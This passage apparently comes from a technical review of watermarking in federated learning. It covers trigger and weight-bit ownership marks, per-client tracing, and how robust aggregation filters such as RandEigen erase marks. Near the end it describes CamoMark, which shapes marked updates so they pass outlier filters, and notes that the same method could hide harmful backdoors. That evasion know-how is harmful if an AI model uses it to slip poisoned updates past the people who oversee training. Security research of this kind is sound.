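These shares measure how much data the conspirators hold more than how many conspirators there are. Each client had 500 CIFAR-10 images, so 10 percent of the clients had 5,000 between them. A thief gains nothing by registering extra accounts without extra data. In a federation of ten equal hospitals, however, a single member has a tenth of the data, and Tekgul and colleagues acknowledge that a thief with more than that could remove the mark. Their scheme therefore suits a phone maker with millions of customers better than a small consortium.

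How well screening works also depends on how the data is divided among clients. When every client had images of all ten classes, one client working alone could recognise 64 percent of the triggers while flagging only 0.8 percent of ordinary images. If its service then answered the recognised triggers at random, the owner would get about 42 matches, fewer than the 47 required.

Whether the accuracy loss is small depends on the type of network. Tekgul and colleagues chose one without batch normalisation for CIFAR-10. When *FedTracker* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to two networks with batch normalisation, accuracy fell from 86–90 percent to 21–33 percent. Noise images give batch normalisation very different averages from those of photographs, and the server has no photographs to correct this with.

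Shao and colleagues solve this by freezing the batch normalisation layers and restricting the retraining. The server adds up how the global model has changed over past rounds. The total, $m$, roughly indicates the direction that improves the ordinary task. If a planned training step $g$ on the triggers points against $m$, the server removes the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{\langle g, m\rangle}{\|m\|^2}\, m \qquad \text{if } \langle g, m\rangle < 0$$

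This kept the loss of accuracy within 1 point. Trigger accuracy was between 81 and 100 percent with 10 to 50 clients.

### Marking by one client

A server can plant a mark only if it can read and change the model. Clients who don't trust the server can use homomorphic encryption, which lets the server average their encrypted weights without decrypting them. The server then cannot read any client's weights or the resulting model, so it cannot retrain the model on triggers.

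Yang and colleagues therefore have one client, the initiator, plant the mark. An earlier scheme by Liu and others, *Secure Federated Learning Model Verification* (2021), also selected one representative client to do this. The initiator trains on its own data and the triggers together, which changes the global weights by some amount $\Delta$. If its weight in the average is $n/N$, only that fraction of the change would reach the next global model. The initiator therefore multiplies its change by $N/n$ before encrypting it:

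$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{n}{N}\cdot\frac{N}{n}\,\Delta + \text{the other clients' weighted changes}$$

With ten equal clients, the initiator multiplies its update by ten, so the mark enters the global model at full strength. Everything else the initiator's model learned in that round does too, including any peculiarities of its data. Because the updates are encrypted, the server cannot detect that one client has enlarged its own.

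The other clients have to trust the initiator, who alone knows the triggers and could plant something harmful along with them. Any other client could enlarge an update in the same way, and the encryption would hide that too.

*Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (2025) covers split federated learning, in which the clients train the lower layers and the server trains the upper ones. Each client plants a pattern trigger through its own data, and the mark spreads into both parts of the network. A client can then claim ownership of either part, or of a full model that a thief has assembled from the two. The client mixes its triggers with ordinary test inputs to check the mark without alerting the server.

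### A mark for every client

If the clients own the model jointly, each may want proof that doesn't depend on the others. In the scheme of Li, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *FedIPR*, every client can plant two secret marks, a trigger set and a string of bits in the weights. Client $k$ minimises

$$L_k = L_{D_k} + \alpha_k L_{T_k} + \beta_k L_{B_k}$$

where the terms are its losses on its ordinary data, its triggers and its bits. The triggers are adversarial examples with assigned labels. No client enlarges its update.

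One model could learn trigger sets from many clients. With 5 to 20 clients and 50 to 300 triggers each, trigger accuracy averaged at least 97.6 percent, even with 6,000 triggers in total. With 20 clients and 100 triggers each, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.5 percent, compared with 91.7 percent without marks.

The bits in the weights have a stricter limit. To store one bit, a client needs a weighted sum of $M$ numbers in the model to be positive or negative, depending on the bit. $K$ clients with $N_b$ bits each impose $KN_b$ such conditions on the same $M$ numbers. Li and colleagues prove that if $KN_b \le M$ and the conditions are independent, some set of weights satisfies all of them. Beyond that limit, there are still weights that give at least this share of the bits correctly:

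$$\frac{KN_b + M}{2KN_b}$$

This amounts to $M$ correct bits plus half of the rest. For example, if ten clients each try to embed 100 bits in the same 600 numbers, at least 80 percent of the bits can be correct. The theorem shows that such weights exist, but not that training will find them. The experimental results mostly agreed with the theorem.

One of Li and colleagues' networks had 896 numbers that could store watermark bits, enough for ten clients to store 89 bits each without conflict. Ten thousand clients with 40 bits each would need 400,000 numbers, and Li and colleagues leave federations of that size to future work. *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models* (2025) lists watermarking by both the clients and the server among the open problems for large models. *FedSOV* (2023) builds on Li and colleagues' scheme and uses unforgeable digital signatures to let many clients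 prove ownership.

The limit doesn't apply to trigger sets, because different labels on unrelated images don't contradict each other. Clients' marks can still conflict if they use similar patterns with different labels. Luo and Chow warn in *Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning* (2024) that the model may then learn neither mark. Individually memorised images are much less likely to conflict.

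A client's mark is evidence that the client took part in training. Li and colleagues use the mark's bits to expose free riders, who return slightly altered copies of old models to get the finished model without contributing. Within 30 rounds, the server could read nearly all of the honest clients' bits but only about half of the free riders' bits, the share expected by chance. However, a more careful free rider could train only on the mark, so a mark does not prove that its owner contributed useful data.

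### A different copy for each client

Every client receives the same global model, so a mark in that model cannot identify which client leaked it. In *FedTracker*, the server therefore plants a common trigger set and then writes a different 128-bit string into the batch normalisation layers of each client's copy. It rewrites the strings every round because averaging mixes them together. In tests with up to 50 clients, the string always identified the right copy. Reading the string requires the leaked model's weights, so a group with only query access can prove ownership but cannot trace the leak.

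*Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025) instead gives each client's copy of the model its own trigger mark, which the group can check through queries. *FedCIP* (2023) has the clients plant the identifying marks, so tracing also works when the server handles only encrypted weights.

### Defences that also remove marks

A malicious client can use its private training to plant a harmful backdoor. Servers that can read the updates use several defences against this:

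- Clipping shortens any update that exceeds a set length. If an initiator has multiplied an ordinary update by ten, clipping it to its ordinary length exactly cancels the multiplication.
- Outlier rejection removes or reduces the influence of updates that differ from the rest. Trimmed mean, for example, drops the highest and lowest values of each weight before averaging, while Multi-Krum keeps the updates that lie closest to others.
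- Added noise hides small differences between updates, including those that carry a backdoor.

These defences act on how unusual an update is. A client's trigger mark makes its update unusual for the same reason that a harmful backdoor does, so a server that blocks harmful backdoors will tend to weaken trigger marks too.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of outlier rejection with ten clients on CIFAR-10. Each client had 80 triggers and 80 bits in the weights. Bulyan both selects nearby updates and applies trimming.

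| How the server combines updates | Trigger accuracy (%) | Bits read correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 79.8 | 100 |
| Bulyan | 68.7 | 98.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 63.3 | 97.5 |

Even the lowest trigger accuracy gives a p-value of about $4 \times 10^{-30}$ if an independent model matches each label one time in ten. That assumption needs checking when the triggers are adversarial examples, because the same example can cause many models to make the same error. When Li and colleagues tested the marked model on triggers made with a different network, it gave the intended label for 9 to 11 percent of them, which is close to chance.

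These marks may have survived partly because many clients planted them at once and did not enlarge their updates. A single marked update among nine ordinary ones would probably stand out more.

Noise did less damage in the same study. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to the weights left trigger accuracy at 93.8 percent or higher, whereas private training erased a CIFAR-10 mark in Szyller and Asokan's experiments. Leaving some clients out of each round, which servers do to save communication, lowered trigger accuracy to 62.5 percent in the worst case.

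### Stronger filters and marks that evade them

Newer outlier filters are much harder to survive, at least for marks in language models. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) tested a statistical text mark instead of a trigger set. Some clients train on generated text whose word choices lean slightly towards a secret pattern, and the finished model picks up the same tendency. After plain averaging, the test detected the mark with a p-value of at most 0.0013. When the server used a filter called RandEigen, the p-value was about 0.5, which is no evidence of a mark, even when 30 percent of the clients planted marks.

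RandEigen projects the updates onto random directions, discards those that stand out, and repeats this until the spread of the remaining updates stops shrinking. Filters of this kind come with a guarantee. If a share $\epsilon$ of the updates is suspect, and the ordinary ones have the average $\mu$ and a largest variance of $\|\Sigma\|$ in any direction, the server's result satisfies

$$\|\mathrm{AGG} - \mu\| \le \beta\,\|\Sigma\|^{1/2}, \qquad \beta = O(\sqrt{\epsilon})$$

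A minority of clients can therefore change the result only slightly in any one round, whether they are planting a harmful backdoor or an ownership mark.

*Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) considers clients who fear that the server's operator will misuse the finished model. Several existing text marks survived plain averaging and two older filters, but none was reliably detectable after filtering with RandEigen. An operator could therefore erase the clients' evidence while appearing only to follow good security practice. Neither study tested trigger sets, but Huang and colleagues note that marks based on mislabelled data closely resemble malicious updates, so there is little reason to expect trigger sets to do better.

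Their own method, CamoMark, exploits the fact that the guarantee limits each round separately. A small change in the same direction every round can add up to a detectable mark. The client keeps its marked text fixed, but adjusts the embeddings $E$, the numbers that represent the text inside the model, so that training on them produces an ordinary-looking update:

$$\min_E \; \|g(E) - g_{\text{ref}}\|^2 + \lambda R(E, E_0)$$

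Here $g(E)$ is the gradient from the marked text, $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the client's estimate of an ordinary client's gradient, and $R$ penalises moving far from the original embeddings $E_0$. When 3.3 percent of the data was marked, the p-value after RandEigen was 0.018, which is weak support for an accusation. When 13.3 percent was marked, it was $5 \times 10^{-11}$.

CamoMark makes a planted behaviour look like ordinary training, and a malicious client could presumably hide a harmful backdoor the same way. If marks like this become common, server operators will find it harder to tell whether an update that passes the filter is safe.

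A server's own mark can also conflict with the clients' marks. In *Coward* (2025), the server plants an out-of-distribution mark to detect malicious clients. Ordinary training weakens this mark only slightly, but planting another backdoor weakens it much more. The server checks every returned model for the mark and leaves a client out of the average if its model's accuracy on the server's trigger is too low. An honest client that plants an ownership trigger could be excluded for the same reason.

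### Confining the clients' triggers

Luo and Chow try to keep the clients' marks while removing the danger. Their method, Sanitizer, treats every backdoor alike and moves it to inputs that no customer would send:

1. In each returned model, the server looks for neurons tied to a backdoor. It raises the model's loss on a few clean images and notes which neurons' weights change most.
2. From the small network that these neurons form, it reconstructs the client's trigger and target label, spreading the work over many rounds.
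3. After training, it teaches the global model to ignore the trigger on natural images, but to give the client's label when the trigger appears on an artificial image made for that client, such as its name on a plain coloured background.

Each client has its own background, so two clients with similar patterns no longer conflict. Luo and Chow report near-perfect verification. Sanitizer also took at most a fifth of the time needed to reconstruct triggers from the full models and used 85 percent less graphics memory.

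The clients must trust the server completely, because it examines their individual models and learns their triggers. Sanitizer therefore can't be used in the encrypted setting of Yang and colleagues, and it doesn't protect against the dishonest operator in Huang and colleagues' scenario. It also searches for only one pattern per client, so it would probably miss a set of individually memorised images, though these are less dangerous.

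Clients who want no triggers in the model can instead embed a watermark as bits in its weights. In Li and colleagues' tests, these bits survived outlier filters almost intact, but a client can read them only if the suspect hands over the model.
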